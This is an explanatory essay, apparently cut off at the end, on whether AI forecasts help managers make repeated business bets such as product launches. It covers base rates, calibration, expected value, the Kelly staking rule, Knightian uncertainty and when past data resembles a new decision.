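# AI advice for business decisions made under uncertainty

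## The argument for treating business decisions as bets

Managers regularly commit money to stock, hires and ventures before they know how these will turn out. AI systems now offer advice on such decisions, often as a probability. Economists, psychologists and management scholars disagree about how much that advice adds to a manager's experience or to a simple rule.

A firm that sells kitchen goods online might review about forty proposals for small launches every Monday, such as a new colour of pan or a knife sharpener, and fund ten of them at roughly $20,000 each. A few months later, each launch has either earned back its cost or failed to. If 156 of the 520 launches funded in a year earn back their cost, the firm's hit rate, meaning the share of chosen options that succeed, is 30%.

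Someone on the team suggests asking an AI system for the chance that each launch will pay, where until now the team has relied on intuition, a judgement that people reach from experience without an explicit calculation. The argument for the change runs like this:

1. The firm makes the same kind of decision again and again.
2. Each time it decides on incomplete information, so even a well-chosen launch can fail.
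3. Records of past launches carry some information about the next one.
4. People use that information inconsistently, or ignore it.
5. So advice that draws on the records and comes as a probability should, on average over many launches, do better than intuition.

The conclusion is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee the result on any particular Monday. It also depends as much on the team's limitations as on good data, because a model would have nothing to add if the team already got everything useful out of the records.

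### Where the steps come from

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers are too ready to see each problem as unique, and they traced two opposite mistakes to this habit. People make forecasts that are too optimistic because they focus on the current plan and neglect how earlier plans went. They also make choices that are too timid, because they weigh each gamble alone and forget that they will face many others, whose gains and losses partly cancel. The kitchen firm could make both mistakes in one meeting if it believed the sales forecast for the knife sharpener but refused to fund it because $20,000 is a lot to lose.

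More recent evidence comes from IT projects. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found a similar earlier one, in the same organisation or industry, for each of the 59 projects that scored seven or more. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package because nobody had yet used it in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites. Each extra point of perceived uniqueness was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The researchers treat the belief in uniqueness as the cause of the overruns, but a correlation can't establish that. "Similar" can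 also be interpreted so loosely that almost any project has a precedent. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a manager's claim that a case has none.

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player with a doctorate in cognitive psychology who now advises venture capital firms, popularized the comparison with betting. She told the interviewer Peter High, in *How The Duchess Of Poker Became A Management Guru*, that "decisions are bets". A person making a decision invests limited resources (money, time, opportunity, goodwill) in one option over the others. The choice fixes a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability and a payoff, and luck influences which of them occurs. A good decision can therefore turn out badly, and Duke calls the error of judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". Duke and the physician Peter Attia have discussed the contrast with chess, where both players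 have complete knowledge. Poker players, like product teams, have to act on partial knowledge.

The records can provide a base rate. In *Wanna Bet?*, a column for statisticians that builds on Duke's idea, Otto and Lee (2026) explain how to calculate one: find similar past cases, called the reference class, and work out what share of them succeeded. Suppose that 80 of the kitchen firm's launches were accessories for a product that already sold well, and that 36 of these succeeded. The base rate for accessories is then 45%, which is a better starting point for judging another accessory than the firm's overall 30%. Otto and Lee give the example of a group, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that expected to finish a textbook within about three years. It took more than twice as long, and an editor who considered comparable groups had made a much closer estimate.

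A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of such days. Untrained people are poorly calibrated. According to Otto and Lee, most people who give ten ranges that they are 90% sure of capture the true answer in only two or three of them. Otto, a career statistician, now captures about seven after practice, which is a large improvement but still overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A system that gave every one of the kitchen firm's launches a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated over the year, but it wouldn't help the firm choose ten proposals out of forty.

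The evidence that people use information inconsistently is probably the strongest part of the argument. Paul Schoemaker and Philip Tetlock give several examples in *Building a More Intelligent Enterprise*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In one study, nine radiologists assessed 96 cases of suspected stomach ulcer for malignancy, then reassessed them a week later in a different order. About 23% of the second assessments differed from the first. In another study, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict their market price. A simple additive score built from the features the experts called most important nearly always predicted better than they did. The usual explanation is that the score uses the experts' knowledge without the variation that comes from tiredness, boredom or the order of the cases.

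Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, called this variation noise and thought it a bigger source of error than bias. He advised, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." The studies behind that advice mostly concern narrow tasks in which every case comes with the same few measurements. Weekly launches of lids and pans look much like these tasks, but buying a rival company doesn't. Schoemaker and Tetlock themselves expect computers to do better on familiar tasks with plenty of data and people to do better on unique ones.

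### Cheap prediction, and what it leaves to people

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb gave the argument its best-known economic form in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016). They describe AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using known information to generate new information. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it and find new uses for it. Cheap arithmetic first changed accounting and later let digital cameras replace film. Cheap prediction should likewise spread from demand forecasting to decisions that nobody had thought of as forecasting problems. The economists argue that it also raises the value of the things used alongside it, above all human judgement.

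Their meaning of "judgement" is narrower than the everyday one. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) a decision maker chooses an action $x$ from a set $X$. The payoff $u(x, \theta)$ depends on the action and on an uncertain state of the world $\theta$. A prediction supplies a signal $s$, which turns the decision maker's initial beliefs about the state into the sharper distribution $F(\theta \mid s)$. The best action is then the one that solves

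$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x, \theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s).$$

Prediction supplies $F$. Judgement means finding out $u$, which is how good or bad each action would be in each state. The three economists assume that this takes human time and effort.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. To use invented numbers, suppose a model puts the chance of fraud at 2%, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500. Approval then has an expected cost of $10. If refusing an honest customer costs $5 in annoyance and lost business, refusal has an expected cost of $4.90, and the bank should refuse. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 instead, the expected cost of refusal is $19.60, and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision changes with the value placed on an annoyed customer. For the kitchen firm, the equivalent questions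 are how much a flop harms the brand, and whether a launch that loses money but teaches the team something counts as a failure.

Researchers disagree about how long this division of labour will last. In the book *Prediction Machines* (2018), the three economists wrote that only humans provide judgement. Kahneman argued instead that a program could learn a person's values by watching their choices and then apply those values without noise. Goldfarb later agreed, on the podcast Justified Posteriors, that a system with enough data could learn to predict judgement, though people's tastes shift and there may never be enough data on some of them. He added that a firm that buys an AI tool already hands some of its judgement to the vendor. The economists' later model, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), separates the skill of spotting an opportunity from the skill of knowing which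 action suits a situation, and treats generative AI as providing aspects of both. So "AI predicts, people judge" is a better description of who should be responsible for each part of a decision than of what AI can do.

### The opposing case

The objection begins with a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as they do at a roulette table. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, they don't know the probabilities and may not know all the outcomes.

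On this view, the kitchen firm doesn't know its odds. Its 156 successes came from last year's shoppers, rivals and advertising prices, and if any of these changes, the 30% describes a market that no longer exists. The model can't detect the change, because nothing in the records looks like it. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, point out that banks' value-at-risk calculations, which estimate how much a bank stands to lose, missed every crisis. The launches that matter most also have no precedents, since a firm earns unusual profits by doing what its rivals haven't done. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI prediction relies on the past, whereas human theories look forward. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2025) similarly warn entrepreneurs that relying heavily on data and on strategies that once worked can lead them to underestimate the unknown. A simple rule,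 such as "fund whatever existing customers keep asking for, if it breaks even at half the hoped-for sales", costs nothing to use, and everyone in the room can check it. Neth and Gigerenzer argue that such rules can be more accurate under uncertainty than methods that use more information. In that case, a model's "37%" adds only false confidence, which leads to bigger bets.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. Neth and Gigerenzer count a problem as risk when people can reliably estimate the probabilities, even if nobody knows them exactly. So the camps mostly disagree about whether a particular set of records gives a reliable estimate, and the answer can differ between two proposals in the same Monday pile. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, offers a scale. At the bottom are forecasts within a familiar pattern, such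 as how much to stock. Above these come the effects of familiar actions, then actions borrowed from other industries, and at the top products or business models that are new to the world. A new pan colour belongs near the bottom, where the betting argument is strong. The firm's first app-controlled oven would be much higher up, where the opposing argument deserves the benefit of the doubt.

### Two meanings of "heuristic"

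Part of the disagreement arises because two schools of psychology use the word "heuristic" differently. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described heuristics as mental shortcuts that are "quite useful" in general but sometimes "lead to severe and systematic errors". For example, a gambler might expect black after a run of reds because a mixed sequence looks more like what a roulette wheel should produce. Tversky and Kahneman's work made the word a near-synonym for bias.

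Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use "heuristic" to mean a tool that deliberately ignores some information to reach a fast decision that holds up under uncertainty. They insist on stating the rule exactly enough to test it, and they criticize older shortcuts as too vague for that. Psychologists had used the same shortcut to explain both the gambler's belief that a streak is due to end and the opposite belief, that a basketball player who has just scored several times will score again. A standard example of a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense is satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard.

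Both schools can accept a neutral definition of a heuristic as a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. Testing can then show whether a given rule does better or worse than a fuller calculation.

A written rule, like an algorithm, is free of noise. If the kitchen firm applies its index-card rule to all forty proposals in the same way every Monday, it gets the consistency that Kahneman wanted from algorithms. He advised people who can't replace a human with an algorithm to make the human behave like one. Evidence of human inconsistency therefore supports rules of any sort over unaided intuition, but it gives no reason to prefer an elaborate model to a simple rule.

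### Two kinds of AI advice

"Asking an AI" can mean two different things. One is using a statistical model, which is a formula or machine-learning system that analysts fit to records of past cases. For the kitchen firm, those records would be the 520 launches, with the price, category, season and advertising budget of each and whether it paid off. The model might give a new garlic press a 38% chance of paying off because similar launches did so at about that rate. The firm can check the model on launches that the analysts left out of the fitting, which is called an out-of-sample test.

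Felin and Holweg explain that developers train a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, by breaking an enormous body of writing into tokens, each roughly a word. The leading models of early 2024 were trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. The model learns which tokens tend to occur together and in what order, and it answers a prompt by predicting what comes next. Asked about the garlic press, it might give a fluent assessment and a 60% chance of success. Both systems make predictions in the economists' sense, but the statistical model predicts whether a launch will be profitable and the language model predicts words. Goldfarb admitted on the podcast that he hadn't foreseen how quickly language would become a prediction problem.

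The language model has uses that the statistical model lacks. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, machine-learning systems detect regularities and produce probabilistic forecasts, while language models extract signals from unstructured material and turn forecasts into something a manager can act on. For the kitchen firm, that material might be customer reviews or a supplier's emails. A language model with access to the launch records can also write and run the code that fits a statistical model to them, so the resulting 38% is based on the firm's own cases. If the language model instead gives 60% straight from the prompt, that may turn out to be a good guess, but it isn't calculated from a set of past launches that the firm can count.

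## Working out what a small edge is worth

A 38% chance of success isn't enough to decide whether to launch the garlic press. The firm also needs to know how much a success brings in and how much a failure costs. Take a firm smaller than the kitchen-goods seller, which makes 200 launches a year. Each launch costs $10,000. A success returns $25,000 and a failure returns nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected value of a launch in dollars, meaning its average profit over many launches of the same kind, is

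$$25{,}000\,p - 10{,}000.$$

This equals zero when *p* is 40%, the break-even probability, at which a bet neither gains nor loses on average. With a forecast 38% chance of success, the garlic press would be a bad bet for this firm. If a success returned $30,000, the break-even probability would be 33%, and the same forecast would justify the launch.

Suppose the team's hit rate is 42% when it relies on intuition and 46% when it takes a model's advice. Average profit per launch rises from $500 to $1,500, and yearly profit from $100,000 to $300,000. The four-point increase triples profit because profit depends on how far the hit rate is above break-even, and that gap grows from two points to six. Each point is worth $50,000 a year, so advice that costs $50,000 a year has to raise the hit rate by one point to pay for itself. A firm with five launches a year would gain only $5,000 from the same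 increase.

The payoff needs to be estimated as carefully as the probability. If a success actually returns $22,000, the break-even probability rises to about 45.5%, and the yearly profit at a 46% hit rate falls from $300,000 to $24,000.

Errors in a probability estimate often do no harm, as Aldous and Bruss (2023) show in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*. When a couple chooses between an outdoor and an indoor wedding venue months ahead, a wrong estimate of the chance of rain matters only if it and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. In the launch example, if the true chance of success is 41%, a forecast of 50% is nine points out, but the firm still funds the launch. A forecast of 39% is only two points out, yet it leads the firm to turn the product down and give up an average of $250. Larger errors put the estimate on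 the wrong side more often and cause bigger losses when they do, so the average loss grows roughly with the square of the typical error, and halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from this principle.

### Luck in one launch and over a year

Even at a 46% hit rate, a single launch loses money 54% of the time. Over 200 launches, the firm needs 80 successes to break even and can expect 92. If the launches are independent, meaning one result doesn't change the chances of another, the number of successes has a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of about seven, and the firm loses money in about 4% of years.

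This happens because average profit grows in proportion to the number of launches, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A smaller edge gives much less protection against a losing year. At 42%, the firm loses money in about 26% of years, and one year's results often aren't enough to tell a 42% team from a 46% team.

The assumption of independence matters more than it seems. Suppose any two launches have a correlation of 0.1. If one of them fails, the chance that the other succeeds drops from 46% to about 41%, a difference that few managers would notice. But 200 launches contain 19,900 pairs, and these small links add up. For *n* launches with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the variance of the number of successes is

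$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With 200 launches and a correlation of 0.1, the term in square brackets is 20.9. The standard deviation rises from seven successes to about 32, and the firm loses money in about 35% of years instead of 4%. The average profit is still $300,000, but the 200 launches protect the firm only about as well as ten independent ones would. Even with 2,000 launches a year, the chance of a losing year would be about 35%.

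Launches can fail together because they share a shipping route, an advertising platform or a group of customers who all cut their spending in the same month. Using one model to judge them all can also link their results. If the model overrates every product that resembles last year's favourites, it will make the same error on dozens of launches at once, whereas the errors of ten managers judging separately might have partly cancelled out. A firm that replaces many judgements with one model should therefore check whether it has become more accurate but also more likely to make many mistakes at once.

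### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered to colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would play if he could make 100 such bets.

The package of 100 tosses is very attractive. It gains $5,000 on average, and the player loses money only if they win 33 tosses or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 tries. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) gives the chance of a loss as 1 in 700, which is higher than the exact figure.

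Samuelson nevertheless called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy of large numbers. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Suppose a person maximizes expected utility, which weights the personal value of each outcome by its probability, and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, this person would refuse the hundredth. Knowing that, they should treat the package as 99 tosses, and the same reasoning removes the 99th toss and then every earlier one. More bets make an overall loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

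The proof is sound, so any dispute must be about its premise. Refusing the toss at *every* level of wealth is a strong condition. The simplest utility function that satisfies it has the same aversion to risk at all levels of wealth. With that function, anyone who refuses Samuelson's toss must also refuse any coin flip that risks $145, even if the prize is a billion dollars. Few people would accept that implication. Rabin (2000) argues in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that the falling value of each extra dollar explains caution about large risks but not the refusal of small favourable bets.

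More realistic assumptions don't justify the colleague's choice. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024), Karl Whelan studied people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer. For one commonly used degree of risk aversion, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept a single toss and at least $1,103 to accept eleven. The required wealth rises with the number of tosses, so somebody too poor to accept one toss would also reject several. Other economists have constructed preferences under which a person would reject one bet and accept many, but these need unusual features, such as a kink in the value of money at exactly the person's present wealth.

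Thirty years after Samuelson's article, Kahneman and Lovallo objected to judging a gamble in isolation, and their objection leads to a different remedy. The colleague could make the two answers consistent by refusing both offers or by accepting both. Kahneman and Lovallo favour accepting both, because they treat the single toss as part of a longer series. This is compatible with Samuelson's theorem, which implies that anyone who rightly accepts the hundred tosses must be willing to accept one at some level of wealth along the way. If the launch firm has a few million dollars in the bank, it would be willing to accept a single gamble at practically every level of wealth it is likely to reach, since losing $10,000 hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to it.

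Samuelson also gave a version of the series argument that works, in which the colleague should have asked to split the bet into 100 tosses of $1 against $2. He similarly noted that an insurance company adds risk by insuring more ships, while dividing the same ships among more owners reduces the risk to each. A firm that spends its $2 million budget on 200 launches instead of one divides its risk in the same way.

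Decent evidence suggests that people misjudge a series of gambles because they can't picture the total. Rabin and Bazerman report experiments by the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, who offered undergraduates 150 favourable gambles for real money. The package gained $6 on average and had a 1 in 300 chance of losing anything. Only 49% accepted, and participants on average put the chance of a loss at one in four. When the researchers showed the possible totals in a picture, 90% accepted. Even accurate forecasts for each launch don't show the possible totals, so a team should also see the spread of results for the whole year.

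Managers show similar caution. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2020), which quotes an article by Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman, 1,500 managers considered a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. The investment would break even on average with a 75% chance of loss, but the managers would tolerate only 18% on average. They were just as cautious when the stake was $10 million. The same article estimates that one company could have improved its performance by 32% if its managers had shared the chief executive's tolerance for risk, but this is much weaker evidence than the survey because it comes from consultants describing one client.

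Some of this caution makes sense for the manager even though it hurts the firm. If each manager's bonus depends on four launches a year with a 46% hit rate, about 37% of managers will lose money in a given year, while the firm, which makes many more launches, loses money in only 4% of years. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* (2012) recommends judging people on a portfolio of results, and cites an oil and gas company that bases rewards on as many as 20 wells. The article in BusinessDay proposes judging the decision separately from its execution. If a new plant fails because demand is weak, the fault lies in the decision to build it, and the project leader is accountable only for construction errors.

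### How much to stake

So far every launch has cost the same. If the firm can vary its stakes and reinvest its profits, it also needs to decide what share of its capital to risk each time. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out a rule for this in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who receives imperfect advance information about results. Betting everything each time gives the highest average capital, but only because a tiny number of gamblers make enormous fortunes while almost all the others go broke.

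Kelly's alternative was to maximize the long-run rate of growth. If a firm stakes a fraction *f* of its capital, and each dollar staked earns a net gain of *b* dollars on success and disappears on failure, the growth rate per bet is

$$G(f) = p\,\log(1+bf) + (1-p)\,\log(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the Kelly rule:

$$f^{*} = p - \frac{1-p}{b}.$$

In the launch example, a $10,000 stake earns a net $15,000 on success, so *b* is 1.5. At a 46% hit rate, the rule gives 0.46 − 0.54/1.5, or 10% of capital. At 42% it gives 3.3%, a third as much, and at 40% it gives zero.

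Suppose an overconfident model puts the chance of success at 46% when the true rate is 42%, and the firm stakes 10% of its capital on each launch. Every launch still has a positive expected value, but the firm's capital shrinks. The table shows what happens to $100,000 after 200 successive launches if the share of successes exactly matches the true rate.

| Share of capital staked on each launch | Final capital if the true rate is 42% | Final capital if the true rate is 46% |
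|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $117,000 | $192,000 |
| 5% | $113,000 | $305,000 |
| 10% | $62,000 | $439,000 |
| 20% | $2,100 | $104,000 |

Mistaking 42% for 46% doesn't change a yes-or-no decision, since both are above break-even, but a firm that uses the forecast to decide how much to stake loses more than a third of its capital through the same mistake.

Aldous and Bruss derive a neat approximation for small edges on bets at even odds. If the true chance exceeds break-even by *δ* and the forecast is wrong by *ξ*, the growth rate is

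$$2\,(\delta^{2} - \xi^{2}),$$

as long as the error doesn't stop the gambler from betting. Growth disappears once the forecast overstates the chance by as much as the true edge over break-even. The last row of the table fits this pattern. A firm stakes 20% when it believes the rate is 52%. If the true rate is 46%, the forecast is six points too high and the true rate is six points above break-even, so the capital hardly grows at all.

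Many gamblers and investors therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Metel (2017) warns in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* that putting estimates into the formula leads to overbetting, which raises risk and lowers returns. Metel got the best returns from a method that allowed for errors in the probabilities and wagered much less. An AI agent for trading on prediction markets, described in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for the same reason. In the table, a quarter of the 10% stake is 2.5%, which makes money at either hit rate. If the model was right, though, it ends with less than half the capital that the full stake would have produced.

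Whether a firm needs this discount depends on whether its forecasts are right on average. The growth formula is linear in *p*, so if launches with a forecast of 46% succeed 46% of the time, the full Kelly stake gives the fastest growth, even though some of those launches had a better chance than others. Aldous and Bruss, who assume errors are equally likely in either direction, found it difficult to improve on the unadjusted rule. But a firm that funds the ten highest forecasts out of forty will tend to pick ones that are too high. A discount is the safer default unless someone has checked the forecasts for the *chosen* launches against results.

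People who know the rule don't always apply it. Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm, gave 61 people $25 each and let them bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. The Kelly stake was 20% of the bettor's balance, yet 18 people bet everything on one toss, and 28% of the group went broke.

AI systems have made similar mistakes. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five language models each bet through a season of English Premier League football five times. All five lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but in seven runs the agent wrote code for it and never used it when betting. One agent accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. The models lost money mainly because their predictions were worse than the bookmakers' odds, so no staking rule could have made them profitable.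 In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out that it had no edge and sensibly cut its bets to pennies. Stronger models have since replaced these ones from early 2026, but the experiment still shows that forecasting and staking are separate skills. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found the same separation among four AI agents, one of which staked an average of $84 from a budget of $100.

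Most firms can't use the Kelly rule exactly as written because it assumes each bet ends before the next begins. If launches take three months to show results, the firm has about 50 open at once, and staking 10% of its capital on each would require five times the money it has.

The rule also assumes that the firm reinvests its profits. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should choose the bet with the highest expected value each week. A product team that gets a fixed budget every January and hands its profits to head office is in much the same position.

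When every stake is small, the Kelly rule and expected value lead to the same decisions. For a firm with $2 million in capital, a $10,000 launch is a stake of 0.5%, which the Kelly rule allows if the chance of success is above 40.3%.

### When the series doesn't protect the firm

A firm that makes a few large bets gets little help from averaging. Suppose the firm spent its $2 million on two launches of $1 million each, with the same odds and proportional payoffs. The expected profit would still be $300,000, but in 29% of years both launches would fail and the firm would lose its whole budget. McKinsey accepts this point. It recommends ignoring risk only for investments below 5% to 10% of a company's total investment budget, and considers chief executives right to be cautious about large, unique ones.

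An irreversible commitment also removes the protection of being able to stop. If the true hit rate turns out to be 38%, each launch loses $500 on average, and a firm that stops after 50 launches has lost about $25,000. A firm that has built a specialized $2 million factory can't limit its loss that way, so it is worth paying to learn something before committing. Suppose the factory has a 46% chance of returning $5 million and otherwise returns nothing. Building it now has an expected profit of $300,000. If a $100,000 trial could reveal the outcome, the firm would build only in the good case, and its expected profit would rise to $1.28 million. Real trials reveal much less, but the comparison shows how much expected profit a firm can give up by assuming it must decide today.

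Repeating a bet makes it more dangerous if a single loss could end the firm. Suppose each launch carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a product-safety claim large enough to close the business. Over 200 launches, the chance of at least one such claim is about 18%. Profits from later launches can't make up for it, because the firm would have closed. Rabin and Bazerman, who otherwise urge managers to ignore modest risks, make an exception when the firm's survival is at stake. The Kelly rule is stricter. It rules out any bet that could wipe out all the firm's capital, whatever the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

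An expected-value calculation can also reveal this risk, but only if it includes the cost of losing the business. If the firm is worth $5 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of closure costs an average of $5,000 per launch, more than three times the $1,500 that a launch earns at a 46% hit rate. A model trained only on the firm's own past launches will omit that cost, because a firm that is still trading has no such loss in its records.

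## Checking whether the past resembles the decision

The 46% hit rate in the launch example has to come from somewhere, and a rate that describes last year's products may not describe this year's. The records may cover customers who have since gone elsewhere, or products too unlike the new one to be informative. Four questions help a manager judge advice that draws on past cases, whether it comes from a statistical model or from a buyer with twenty years in the trade:

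1. Are there enough similar cases?
2. Is the environment stable, so that what worked before still works?
3. Does feedback arrive, so that the firm learns how its decisions turned out?
4. Does the firm's own action change the outcome?

Past cases are most useful when the answers are yes to the first three and no to the fourth.

### When experience deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that a human expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman was famous for documenting errors of judgement, while Klein, as McKinsey's *Strategic decisions when can you trust your gut* describes, studied how intuition helps people make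 good decisions in firefighting and intensive care. They looked for where they disagreed and found little.

Regular doesn't mean certain. As in poker, experience can pay off even though luck still decides many individual results.

By this standard, a buyer at the kitchen firm who has followed hundreds of launches from proposal to sales figures may have an intuition worth hearing. A finance director who has bought two companies in twenty years probably doesn't have one about buying companies. The director may feel just as sure as the buyer, so a colleague's confidence is a poor guide, and the number of similar decisions they have followed through to a result is a more useful one.

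A statistical model can't find a regularity that doesn't exist, and it needs records of how past cases ended, just as a person needs feedback. But it can use regularities too weak for a person to notice. Suppose the kitchen firm's launches succeed 34% of the time when existing customers had asked for the product and 26% of the time when they hadn't. A buyer who watches 20 launches of each kind has about a 35% chance of seeing no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. In the firm's records of the year's 520 launches, split evenly between the two kinds, that chance falls to about 3%.

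People sometimes have the advantage over a model because they use cues that were never recorded. A buyer may have learned to distrust a supplier who answers questions about delivery dates too quickly. The launch records have no column for that cue, so a model fitted to them can't use it.

### How many cases, and how old

The number of cases a firm needs depends on how close the decision is. In the launch example, the true hit rate is six points above break-even, so an estimate is useful only if it is precise enough to reveal a gap of that size. The observed share of successes typically misses the true rate by about ten points with 25 similar launches and by about three with 275.

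Few firms have 275 close matches among their own past decisions, but they can also use other firms' cases. A board may approve only one acquisition in its members' careers, yet thousands of other companies have made one. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues in which machine-learning models trained on many past acquisitions predicted the stock market's reaction better than human decision makers did. A share-price reaction comes within days and is easy to score, but there is less evidence on whether acquisitions pay off over ten years.

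The other way to get more cases is to go further back, which works only if the environment is stable. Suppose the launch firm can estimate this year's hit rate from last year's 200 launches or from the last three years' 600. If nothing has changed, the longer record is better, with a typical error of about 2.0 points against 3.5. But if customers have been losing interest and the true rate has dropped three points a year, last year's rate is on average three points too high and the three-year rate six. Once chance is included, the typical error is about 4.6 points for the short record and 6.3 for the long one, so the extra 400 launches make the estimate worse.

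Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, described in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. The article's example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu infections from online searches. It had learned from earlier years that infections were high in winter and low in summer. Its predictions failed in 2009, when swine flu first appeared in March and peaked in October. Google's engineers set out to improve the algorithm. Gigerenzer says people can respond to such a failure by making the algorithm more complex or by accepting that the world isn't stable enough for a complex algorithm.

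A complex model picks up more detail than a simple one. It can learn that red pans sell in November, that shoppers on one advertising platform return a lot of knives, and hundreds of other patterns. In a stable market, each of these patterns improves the forecast a little. When the market changes, each can become a source of error, while a rule that uses only one or two factors has fewer ways to go wrong. This is a reason to expect simple rules to do well under uncertainty, but direct tests are needed to show how often they beat complex models.

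The principle also becomes impossible to disprove if people call a market unstable only after a complex model has failed in it, so a firm needs a way to judge stability in advance. In slides for a 2021 talk, Gigerenzer recommends testing predictions out of population as well as out of sample. An ordinary out-of-sample test might set aside a random fifth of the launches from 2023 to 2025, but those come from the same market as the rest, so a model could pass and still fail the following year. A harder, out-of-population test is to fit the model to 2023 and 2024 and check it on 2025, or fit it to British customers and check it on German ones. If accuracy drops sharply, the environment is less stable than the ordinary test suggested.

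The speed of change also matters. A model that the firm refits every week can keep up with a slow drift in taste, even if it would be useless after two years without an update. A simple rule such as "fund whatever existing customers keep asking for" also stops working if those customers are ageing and the next generation wants something else.

### Feedback and the firm's own part in the result

The kitchen firm learns within months whether a launch earned back its cost, while venture investors can wait most of a decade for their results. Slow feedback is most harmful when the environment changes faster than the results come in. If an investor needs eight years to learn which software companies succeeded, and the software business changes every three, the investor's records will always describe the industry as it was before the latest changes.

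Feedback also has to concern the outcome that the firm cares about. In an essay for *Can AI Do Strategy?* (*Strategy Science*, March 2026), Mari Sako of Oxford borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. In an easy task, the action has a simple link to an outcome that people can observe and measure reliably. In a hard task, what works depends on context in ways that nobody has worked out. Sako thinks many strategic decisions are hard in this sense, because so many factors affect a company's performance that it is difficult to isolate the effect of one decision.

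Firms also get feedback only on the options they choose. The kitchen firm funds ten of its forty proposals each week and never learns what the other thirty would have earned. A model trained on the funded proposals has little information about the kinds the team usually rejects, which may include the ones the team misjudges most.

Managers skip the fourth question most often. A business forecast, unlike a weather forecast, leads to an action that changes the result. The opening essay of *Can AI Do Strategy?*, by Felipe Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger, gives the example of DoorDash, a food-delivery company. Its analysts might find that people who receive discount coupons are much more likely to order, and conclude that the company should send more. A closer analysis shows that the coupons cause only some customers to buy. Many of the others would have ordered anyway, and discounting their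 orders loses money.

The kitchen firm could make the same mistake with advertising. Suppose launches with large advertising budgets succeed more often. This could be because advertising works, or because the team gives the largest budgets to the products it already likes best. A model can predict success accurately from the budget in either case, but a bigger budget would help only in the first. Setting the budgets of a few dozen launches at random would show which explanation is right. Without such an experiment, the firm can use its records to forecast what will happen if the team continues as before, but they are much less useful for predicting what will happen if it changes its approach. A model's own advice can cause the same confusion, since a team that spends extra money on the products with the highest forecasts will help those forecasts come true.

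### Knight's objection

All of this assumes that the firm could, with enough care, put the decision into a class of similar ones, which Knight doubted. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, examined Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, along with drafts, letters and class notes, to establish what he meant by the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

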